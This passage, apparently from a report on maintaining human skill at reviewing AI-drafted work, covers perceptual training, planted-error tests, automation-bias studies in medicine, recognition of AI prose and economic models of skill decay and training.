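*Applying perceptual and adaptive learning techniques for teaching introductory histopathology* (Krasne, Hillman and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this module on first- and second-year medical students. The students became much better at recognising the patterns, and most of the gain lasted six to seven weeks, according to Insight LT's *Histopathology PALM Training*, a page promoting the modules. *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* (Salava and Salmela, 2022) describes 39 students in Finland who completed similar modules before, during and at the end of a dermatology course. Their accuracy rose significantly, but the course itself may account for some of the gain.

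A small trial with trainee anaesthetists had a comparison group and a longer follow-up. Twelve trainees spent up to half an hour on a module about ultrasound images of the heart, and twelve did not. Six months later, those who had used the module had improved significantly more. Insight LT's *Research Summary* adds that their scores were similar to those of specialist faculty. That claim rests on finding no statistically significant difference, and a comparison with only twelve trainees could have missed a sizeable one.

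All these results come from tests on images, not patient care. The method would also suit short drafts better than long ones. A clinic could show a doctor a patient's message, three lines of medical history and a reply, and have her choose between "sound", "wrong fact", "missing warning" and "missed emergency". She could judge dozens of replies in half an hour. A lawyer can't learn to find clause 9 this way, because much of the difficulty is in reading a long lease without knowing what to look for.

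### Planting faults in live work

People know when they are taking an ordinary test, so airports test baggage screeners without warning. They use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. If the screener flags the bag, she learns that the threat was fictitious. If she doesn't, she learns what she missed. This gives her immediate feedback on a kind of object she might otherwise never see in her career.

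The projected threats also provide a record of each screener's performance, but the record builds up slowly. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005) recommended pooling results until the sample is large enough, using a large, representative image library, and allowing for how hard each image is. Real bombs are so rare that it is almost impossible to measure whether the practice helps screeners catch them.

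Most forensic laboratories give their staff labelled proficiency tests, and an analyst may take more care over these than over ordinary casework. The Houston Forensic Science Center also plants whole cases, which its quality team invents and submits as if they came from the police. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, by Callan Hundl and colleagues (2020), the centre submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. A laboratory can therefore disguise tests well, even from people who know that some are coming. But the programme checks the laboratory's work, and these figures don't show that it makes analysts more skilled.

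Planted faults might also counter the tendency to miss faults when they are rare. The most promising evidence comes from *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), in which Jeremy Wolfe's group had volunteers search simulated luggage for weapons. The volunteers worked through long stretches with few weapons and no feedback, interrupted by short bursts with many weapons and full feedback. After these bursts they remained more willing to report a weapon, which restored part of the lost detection but also produced more false alarms. There seems to be no trial of such bursts with people who review documents. A clinic could run one by having its doctors begin some days with ten practice drafts, half of them faulty, and comparing how many planted errors they then catch with how many they catch on days without the warm-up.

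Scattering planted errors through the day's drafts could work differently, by giving reviewers a reason to expect faults. Suppose 2% of real drafts are faulty and the clinic plants errors in enough others to bring the total to 4%. If a reviewer treats planted and real faults alike, the best checking time under Lijo's formula, with his example costs, rises from about four minutes per draft to nearly eight. She would then catch more real faults too. But missing a planted error harms no patient, so this works only if she cares about her score and can't tell which errors are planted.

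When a clinic plants errors in live work, the software must hold back any reply with a planted error that the reviewer approves, tell her about the error and give her the original draft to review. A clinic that can't guarantee this shouldn't plant errors in messages to real patients.

### Collections of AI failures

A library can also show reviewers where a particular AI tends to go wrong. Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag (2022) tested this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. They wrote an algorithm that picks a small set of examples showing where an AI is strong or weak. People answered the example questions, saw whether the AI had been right, and wrote down what they had learned about when to rely on it. People who drew the right lessons did better on new questions, but many drew the wrong lessons from the examples.

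In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and another group of colleagues had a language model describe each of these areas in words. Participants practised on examples from each area and read its description. The training raised accuracy by about 5% when people spotted traffic lights in blurry photographs, but made little difference when people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. Spotting traffic lights needs no special knowledge, so a person who knows that the AI fails on dark images can check them herself, whereas learning that the chatbot is weak on biology doesn't enable her to answer a biology question.

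Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known public collection of AI failures in law, a database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. It passed 500 decisions in late 2025 and has kept growing. The database is good evidence that the problem is common, and any junior lawyer who reads a few of the decisions will probably check her citations.

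A list of AI failures that judges or opponents have caught would make a poor library for training judgement, because it leaves out the failures they missed. Suppose that AI-drafted filings contain 100 fake citations and 100 overlooked clauses, and that opponents notice 80 of the fake citations but only five of the overlooked clauses. Fake citations would then make up 94% of the list, although they are only half of the faults. A lawyer who trained on it would get very good at catching fake citations, which a simple program could find, but would get little practice at spotting overlooked clauses. She would also see no sound filings, so she couldn't learn when to leave a draft alone.

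A firm that logs the errors its own reviewers find will have the same problem, but it can reduce it by having two experts separately search a random sample of approved drafts. If one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found, the second expert has found half of the first one's faults. If she also found half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. Together the experts found 25, so they both missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one expert to see is usually hard for the other.

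Unlike mammograms, a collection of AI failures can go out of date when the model is updated. A new version of the clinic's software may stop overlooking kidney problems and start giving outdated vaccine advice, so a doctor trained on the old failures will look for the wrong errors. In an RSNA press release about using PERFORMS sets to test an AI system, lead researcher Yan Chen warns that an AI's performance can also drift when its operating environment changes. The clinic can keep the patients' messages from its library, have each new version draft replies to them, and get experts to check what has changed. A dangerous reply remains a good test of whether a doctor understands kidneys even if the current software would no longer write it, but the reviewer's idea of how often each fault occurs goes out of date.

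### Building a test for one team

For example, a clinic with ten doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients might want to know how well the doctors tell faulty replies from sound ones, and whether they are getting worse at it. The clinic would need 100 faulty and 100 sound replies, each with the patient's message and the relevant part of the patient's record.

The clinic first decides which faults matter because, as Gan and Gan point out, planted errors measure detection only of the kinds of error planted. It might choose 40 missing warnings or questions, 30 wrong facts, 20 missed emergencies and 10 blatant mistakes. A doctor who misses the blatant ones probably wasn't reading. Two doctors from another clinic check 200 AI-drafted replies and correct any errors they find. An editor then puts one fault into each of 100 of those replies, including some faults that the two doctors had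 removed.

Clumsy editing can reveal which replies are faulty, for instance if a paragraph ends abruptly where a warning used to be. To check for this, the clinic can show some of the replies, without the patients' messages or records, to someone with no medical training. If that person can pick out the faulty ones, the editor needs to redo them.

The doctors work at their usual pace and either approve each reply or flag it with a few words about why. Geller and colleagues counted a cancer as found only if the radiologist marked the right place on the image. The clinic needs a similar rule, because a doctor might flag a reply about a blood clot only for its greeting and miss the fault. The clinic also counts flags on sound replies to get the false-alarm rate.

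Suppose one doctor catches 50 of the 100 faults and flags 5 of the 100 sound replies, for a d′ of about 1.64. If she took another test of the same kind, her score would differ somewhat by luck. The standard error measures how much:

standard error = √[ H(1 − H) ÷ (n × h²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (m × f²) ]

H is her hit rate, F is her false-alarm rate, and n and m are the numbers of faulty and sound replies. The heights of the bell curve at z(H) and z(F) are h and f, here 0.399 and 0.103. The faulty replies contribute 0.016 to the sum and the sound ones 0.045, so the standard error is the square root of about 0.060, or 0.25. Her true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1. If she keeps flagging 5% of sound replies, her true hit rate might be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

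Three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the sound replies, because five false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Adding sound replies therefore reduces it much more than adding faulty ones. Gan and Gan give the standard errors for the first and third rows below, and the rest follows from the formula.

| Faulty replies | Sound replies | Standard error of d′ | Difference between two tests needed to rule out luck |
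|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The figures in the last column are larger than you might expect because chance affects the results of both tests. With 100 replies of each kind, the doctor's d′ would have to fall by about 0.7 before the clinic could be reasonably confident that she had got worse. At the same false-alarm rate, that means catching 24% of the faults instead of 50%. With 400 sound replies, a fall to about 33% would be enough. Even then, the test would detect a true decline of exactly that size only about half the time.

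A test of this size can therefore show that someone has lost a large part of her skill, or that a newcomer is far behind her colleagues, but it can't show an ordinary year's decline. If the doctor went from catching 50% of the faults to 42%, her d′ would fall by only 0.2. She could lose that much every year for three years before the test could detect the decline. The test also can't rank people whose scores are fairly close. Reviewers A and B from the earlier example had d′ scores of 1.64 and 1.23 after reading 200 drafts each, and luck could easily explain that gap.

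The clinic can learn more by looking at all ten doctors together, one of the solutions Gan and Gan suggest. If luck affects each doctor separately, the average of ten scores is about three times as precise as one score, and a fall of about 0.2 in the team's average would stand out. But if next year's replies were harder, everyone would seem to have declined. To prevent this, the clinic can prepare two sets of replies at the start. Five doctors take set A this year and set B next year, and the other five take them in the opposite order.

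Under this plan, the doctors can't discuss the answers until everyone has taken both sets, so the clinic needs separate replies for teaching. It can draw the test and teaching replies from one library, as long as it retires a test reply once anyone has seen the answer.

The test will probably overstate the share of faults that doctors catch in normal work, because half of the test replies are faulty and the doctors will be more suspicious than usual. The extra suspicion should hardly affect their d′ scores. To learn how many faults get through in normal work, the clinic has to plant some in the drafts doctors review each day. If a doctor reviews 40 drafts a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, she will see four a week and reach 100 in about six months.

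## What domain expertise adds, and where it fails

If the clinic's ten doctors take that test, some will probably catch more faults than others. A doctor who does well might know more medicine, know this particular software better, or know more about AI in general. The first is domain expertise, which is knowledge of the draft's subject, such as the fact that ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys. The second is knowledge of how a particular AI system errs. A doctor might have noticed, for example, that the clinic's software tends to leave out warnings. The third is general AI literacy, which covers how language models work, how to word a request, and the fact that a fluent answer can be false. AI literacy gives a doctor a reason to check the reply, and knowing the software helps her see where to look, but she won't recognise the missing warning unless she also knows about the risk to kidneys.

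### Faults that only subject knowledge reveals

Any careful programmer can find some bugs, but others are visible only to someone who knows what the code is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Anthropic's model Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, including a wrong leap-year rule for century years. When finding the bug required knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate that lay between known rates. In all five attempts, the AI raised a side issue about sorting and declared the function correct. The experiments didn't include human reviewers, but someone who knew how that field calculates rates would have had a reason to question the method.

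In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who tested an AI system that answers questions about research papers found faults that take domain knowledge to notice. One expert saw that an answer was inconsistent because the system had failed to account for two states being mutually exclusive. A reader who didn't know that they were would have missed the inconsistency.

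*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a *Nature Medicine* study by Orson Xu of that department and colleagues. Nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary-care doctors, used an AI tool that gave skin diagnoses with plain-language explanations. Among lay people, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

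Xu suggests this is because an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation itself as evidence. The students' results suggest that this takes practice as well as textbook knowledge, although students and doctors also differ in age and confidence. But the doctors became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

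### What experience was worth to radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that even very experienced doctors could be misled by wrong suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a suggested category for each one. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

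| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that he had expected wrong suggestions to mislead less experienced radiologists, but was surprised that they also misled the most experienced.

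The experienced radiologists lost no accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right, as they would have if they had simply resisted every suggestion without knowing better. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, so their deference may have been fairly reasonable. A beginner who is unsure of her own rating and has just seen ten good suggestions in a row has some grounds for accepting the eleventh.

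These percentages don't show how often radiologists go wrong at work. As Sánchez points out, the experiment used no real AI system, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than with no suggestions, so part of the gap between the two columns could come from the help that right suggestions gave. And a rating counts as wrong even if it is off by only one category.

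A later eye-tracking study, which Sánchez also reviews, did measure what readers could do alone. Ten people who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers had the expertise to find most of these cancers but didn't fully use it when the AI was there. The study was small, though, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

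### Giving up a right answer

A doctor can even give the right answer and then abandon it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had finished their specialist training at least ten years earlier. The physicians answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

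Overall, CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctors kept their own answer only 31 times. When they thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, they did so in just 8 of 23.

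A passage cited for a wrong answer can't prove it, but it can discuss the right disease and the right drug without settling the question. The same could happen with the bakery's memo. An AI draft might cite the real case in which a tenant withheld rent and won, and describe it accurately. A lawyer who looks it up may feel that she has verified the advice, even though that tenant's lease had nothing like clause 9. If she had already written "probably can't withhold", she might change her answer because of the citation.

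The estimate of 8 in 23 is very rough, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. Doctors who already doubted their first answer may have been quicker to see support for another one. Some right answers must also have been lucky guesses, and giving up a guess when someone offers evidence is sensible. Still, all these doctors had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, as reviewers are sometimes advised to do. Committing first gives a reviewer her own answer to compare with the draft, but she can still choose the wrong one.

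### Twenty hours of AI training

Employers often respond to such results by offering staff a course on AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the physicians recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

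Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty ones scored 73.3%. The two groups' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, says the errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors, so the physicians should have had the medical knowledge to catch them. They had also been trained to look for errors.

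Sánchez notes that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. The trial also had no group working without AI. Physicians in the error-free group received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the others received them for only three. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from the others lacking good advice rather than believing bad advice.

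Sánchez describes an experiment that gives another reason not to expect too much from a course on language models. Physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally under either label. If doctors defer to confident advice whatever its source, teaching them how ChatGPT works addresses only part of the problem.

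The warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every draft, so it may make a reviewer more suspicious without improving her ability to tell sound drafts from faulty ones (her d′). To improve that ability, she needs information that differs between the two.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that provided such information. The 72 physicians, again all trained in AI literacy, could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

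Because the physicians saw the benchmark score and the traffic light together, the trial can't show which one helped. The light may have made them think harder about doubtful cases, or they may have just followed it. Following it would work only for faults that the other models could detect. AI judges are poor at noticing omissions, so a clinic's traffic light might well show green for the ibuprofen reply, giving the doctor even less reason to think about kidneys.

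### Recognising machine-written prose

People who use language models a lot can become very good at recognising AI prose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read 60 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half written to match by GPT-4o, using the same titles. The five readers who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for AI. The four who didn't use them for writing caught 56.7% and mistook 52.5%. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds of article apart, was about 0.1, compared with 3.3 for the frequent users. They were still nearly as confident, rating their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 against the frequent users' 4.39.

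The frequent users looked for words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The others often took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. A majority vote of the five frequent users misjudged only one of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had altered to evade detection.

They managed this without any training from the researchers, probably because their daily work had provided it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph knows that a machine wrote it, so each paragraph is a correctly labelled example of machine prose. The errors in it aren't labelled, so years of using AI could make a professional very good at recognising its style but teach them little about its errors.

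Clinicians have done much worse at guessing who wrote a text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals read 20 replies to patients, half by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They correctly attributed 73% of the AI's replies to AI, but they also attributed half of the doctors' replies to it, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. In another study in the same review, 392 lay people were right about 65% of the time for both kinds of reply, a d′ of almost 0.8. The two studies used different messages, so the lay people weren't necessarily better, but there is no sign that medical knowledge helped. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports that teachers have a similar problem and often mistake weak GPT texts for students' work.

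The study of data management plans suggested that recognising AI prose is no substitute for finding errors. Russell and colleagues asked their readers who had written each article, not whether it was true. The professionals in Kaur's study saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's replies and the doctors'. Recognising AI prose might still help a partner notice that a chatbot wrote a junior's supposedly unaided memo.

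The skill may also weaken as models change, more for some readers than for others. When Russell and colleagues switched to o1-Pro, a more advanced OpenAI model, four of the five frequent users still caught at least 90% of its articles. The fifth, who had caught 86.7% of GPT-4o's articles, caught only 16.7% of o1-Pro's, and none once the researchers had o1-Pro make its writing more human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Another reader, who focused on vocabulary, had trouble with Claude, which overuses different words. But o1-Pro dates from late 2024, so these results can't show how well the same readers would do with the models of 2026.

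### How far to rely on experts

Long experience doesn't guarantee good judgment. Experienced radiologists in the mammography study misrated more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions, and the long-haul captains who strayed outside licensing limits also had many years of experience. A law firm therefore has reason to include its partners in practice and testing. A partner's years in the job show that she had the chance to learn, but she may no longer apply what she learned.

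It is less clear what kind of upkeep experts need. Most of the failures in this section look like deference rather than lost knowledge, because the doctors had just given the right answer or could find the cancer on their own. Writing a memo each week may keep a partner's knowledge fresh without changing what she does when a persuasive draft contradicts it. She probably also needs practice resolving such disagreements, with someone to tell her afterwards whether she or the draft was right. A case library can provide that, particularly if some of its faulty drafts cite real authorities that don't quite support them.

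Expertise does give some protection against AI errors. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners, and doctors resisted convincing explanations that misled lay people. How much expertise helped varied between studies, perhaps because the tasks differed or because some doctors had formed their own view before seeing the AI's. All these doctors were judging a diagnosis or a rating, which is much shorter than a legal memo. A long draft gives an expert more chances to notice that something is wrong, but she also has to read more before she reaches the error.

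Expertise can also make people too reluctant to accept good advice. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Chanda and colleagues' results show some sign of this. In 61 of the 171 decisions where the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor didn't adopt CORA's answer. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or not known how to ask for them.

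Telling experts to be more sceptical could therefore make them reject more good advice along with the bad. A partner can trust her objections most on subjects she knows well. Even a senior property lawyer is closer to the inexperienced radiologists when she reviews a tax memo.

Expertise can look less valuable than it is when the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI is wrong on only 20 of 1,000 mammograms, and radiologists perform as they did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The very experienced would rate 81.6% of the mammograms correctly and the inexperienced 78.5%, a difference of about three percentage points. Of the 20 mammograms the AI got wrong, the very experienced would rate about nine correctly and the inexperienced about four. Those five mammograms would account for only about half a point of the difference, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice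 them.

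## What upkeep costs and who pays

The cost of keeping experts sharp is easier to see than the benefit. The lawyer in the illustrative week spends 2 hours and 35 minutes on practice. If her firm could otherwise bill that time at $500 an hour, the practice costs about $1,300 a week, or roughly $60,000 over 46 working weeks. This overstates the loss, because the firm can charge something for her Monday memo, which answers a real client's question. But it leaves out the time of the colleague who corrects the memo.

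Economists treat the ability to judge work as a stock that wears out and needs replacing. Fourie predicts that when AI text replaces the practice that forms judgement, people's assisted work improves now but their unaided ability declines later. Gan and Gan count a team's ability next year as what remains from this year plus what new practice and training add.

Some people used to do part of this upkeep themselves, because they liked writing and did a lot of it. Fourie conjectures that enjoyment may help maintain skill in this way. He also cites four experiments with 3,562 participants in which working with AI improved performance but left people less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. If that holds for lawyers, a firm can't count on them to practise for pleasure.

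### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

The clinic could buy a second program to check every AI-drafted reply for drug risks. The doctors would still read the replies, but the program would catch many faults that they would miss. If it went down, or patients started taking a new drug that wasn't in its database, the doctors would have to find those faults alone. Gan and Gan's model shows why a clinic with a better program may be worse prepared for this.

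The model measures skill as d′², the square of the sensitivity index, because independent sources of evidence add up on that scale. People with no training for the task start at 0.25. If training adds 1 unit and the program scores 2.25 on its own, the total is 3.5, which makes d′ about 1.87. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the doctors and the program together then catch 59% of the faults. The same calculation shows what a second unit of skill would add:

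| Automated checker | Faults caught with 1 unit of skill | Faults caught with 2 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| Weak (d′² of 2.25) | 59% | 68% | 9 points |
| Strong (d′² of 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

The second unit costs the same in every row. With a strong checker, it adds almost nothing while the checker works, but it would add 14 points if the checker failed. An organisation that weighs costs against benefits multiplies those 14 points by the chance of failure, so it buys less skill than it would with a weak checker.

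Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each chooses the amounts of practice and training that minimise its total cost, including all the harm from missed faults. The checker then fails after working well for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Faults caught while it works | Faults caught when it first fails | Faults caught ten periods later |
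|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose illustrative values for the costs, the rate at which skill fades (15% per period) and the share of time the checker is out of action (20%). The direction of the result is more credible than its size. The gap closes over ten periods because each organisation starts rebuilding its skill as soon as the checker fails.

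In the simulation, the organisation with the best checking program foresees that its staff will lose skill, and accepts this because it still does better overall. Over the long run it misses 8.8% of faults, against 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest program. When the programs fail, however, it misses 41.3%, against 23.0%. Most patients would therefore be better off at a clinic with the best program, but those seen while the program is down would be worse off.

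An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill in reserve. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of faults when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. An organisation that bears less than about 3.4% never pays for training. A clinic's share depends partly on whether patients sue and whether they can tell that a bad reply made them ill.

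The clinic could instead set a minimum level of skill, for example that its doctors must be able to catch half of the faults whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this costs nothing extra with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, the minimum adds about 15% to costs, but the total is still only 0.81 per period, compared with 1.20 with the intermediate checker. A clinic in this position could fund its doctors' practice from what the better software saves.

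This assumes that the software and the doctors partly replace each other. A program that gives doctors information only an expert can interpret might make their skill more valuable. Gan and Gan also show that when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms (below about 2.3%) and catches few faults, better checking can make extra skill more useful, because neither checking nor skill is enough alone.

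### Retraining takes time

A manager might decide to let skills fade and retrain people if the software ever fails. Whether this works depends on how quickly skill fades and how long the training takes. In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation needs a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. Staff who start at exactly 1 will be at 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so they fall short on three of the four decisions they have to make before help arrives. To stay at 1 or above throughout, they have to start higher:

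starting skill = required skill ÷ (share that survives each period)^(lag − 1) = 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

On the day the software fails, they therefore need 37% more skill than the task requires. If training took eight periods to help, they would need more than twice the required level.

If the clinic requires its doctors to catch 50% of faults at a false-alarm rate of 5%, they need to be catching about 60% when the failure begins. If they start at 50%, they will be catching only about 41% by the fourth decision.

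The loss rate and the length of a period are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how fast reviewers of AI drafts lose their skill. The clinic would need a smaller reserve if the doctors regained skill just by checking replies without the program, or if some trainees were already due to finish. The length of each failure also matters. Twelve one-week failures and one twelve-week failure give the same average availability, but a month of training would finish too late to help with any of the short failures and in time to help for most of the long one.

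### When trained people can leave

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that trains its staff benefits later, but in practice another firm may hire them away before then. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that has to allow for this risk. Its workers are less productive than the AI, so involving them lowers output whenever the AI functions. The firm may still involve them, because they have to do the job alone when the AI fails.

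For example, say the AI completes 90% of tasks correctly and a worker alone completes 50%. If involving her lowers the success rate a quarter of the way to hers, the firm gets 80% of tasks done correctly instead of 90%. In exchange, she may be able to complete 55% or 60% alone next year.

In the model, her skill fades when she leaves the work to the AI and grows when she stays involved and occasionally has to take over. The level of involvement that keeps her skill constant is:

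γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here γ is the rate at which unused skill fades, φ is the rate at which she learns, and π is the share of the time the AI fails. In one of the researchers' numerical examples (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), her involvement has to be 57% of the maximum if the AI fails 45% of the time. If it fails only 5% of the time, her involvement has to be 92%, because she gets so little practice at taking over. A more reliable AI therefore increases the involvement she needs to keep her skill, and it also gives the firm less reason to maintain that skill.

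Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's reliability from the quality of its output when it works. In their model, if workers can't leave, better output doesn't change how much the firm involves them, because the firm needs their skill only when the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's model, people and software check the same work, so better output from the software reduces investment in people even if the software fails just as often. Delegated drafting is closer to Gan and Gan's case, since a professional reads every draft.

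A firm that pays to train its workers may lose them to competitors, a problem the economist Gary Becker described in 1962. A lawyer who can judge a lease memo is useful to any property law firm, so if one firm pays for her to practise that skill, a competitor can offer her a higher salary and get the benefit. Becker concluded that in a competitive market workers would pay for such general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn. Later economists pointed out that frictions in real labour markets let firms recover some of the cost, which helps explain why many firms do train people.

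Singh and colleagues find that mobility can also encourage training. If firms in an industry all pay about the same, a firm can attract staff by offering work that keeps them skilled. Such a firm tends to favour people who are already close to the AI's level, since extra skill raises their future pay the most, whereas a firm whose workers can't leave involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn and cost the least. Firms may also divide into those that train people and those that hire them afterwards.

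This would be bad news for a junior who has barely started. The model is less informative about a partner with twenty years' experience, because it assumes that people who are already as good as the AI keep their skill. Its results also come from equations rather than from observing firms. Still, some employers seem to see a reason to act. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw staff losing skills. They also report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

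### How juniors paid for their training

Law firms traditionally dealt with Becker's problem by charging clients for juniors' work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano notes that a firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The firm recovers the cost of training her before she has enough experience to attract competitors. If AI reviews the contracts, clients will stop paying those rates for a beginner, and the firm will have to find another way to pay for her training.

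Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when it is still profitable to take on an apprentice. In their analysis, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI if a trained graduate using AI produces more than e (the mathematical constant, about 2.72) times the value that the AI produces alone. Below that ratio, experts have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could make apprenticeships collapse.

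A simplified case shows why the threshold could be e. An apprentice works for nothing and may leave whenever she likes. She stays only if the value of what she knows keeps growing at least as fast as she discounts the future, say at 20% a year. Her master keeps whatever she produces. He gains from a longer apprenticeship because he gets more years of free work, but he also has to start her off knowing less, which makes her early years less productive. If a graduate produces X a year, the apprentice's discount rate is r and training lasts T years, his profit in today's money is:

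X × T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T is 1/r, which is five years when r is 20%. The apprentice then starts by producing X/e, about 37% of what a graduate produces. An AI that can only do work below that level leaves the master no worse off, because his apprentices never did such work. If the AI reaches 50% of a graduate's output, the master has no use for anyone less skilled than that, so he has to start apprentices at a higher level, and the training shrinks to about three and a half years.

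AI can also raise what a graduate produces, which increases X. Rayo told Kellogg Insight, in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species*, that the outcome depends on a race between these two effects. Few firms could calculate the ratio for their own juniors, and law firms pay juniors a salary, which the master in the simplified case does not. Firms can still use the model as a rough guide. A junior is a good investment if experienced lawyers with AI produce far more valuable work than AI does alone, and a poor one if clients can barely tell the difference.

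Even if just as many juniors find jobs, AI could change whom they learn from. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, assumes that juniors learn tacit knowledge by working beside an expert. For example, an outstanding property lawyer who used to need four juniors might now need only two. The other two find jobs with less able lawyers who previously could not get enough staff. All four are employed and the profession produces more, but only two learn from the best lawyer, and the others will pass on what they learned from weaker ones. In Ide's model, this can slow economic growth and leave society worse off overall.

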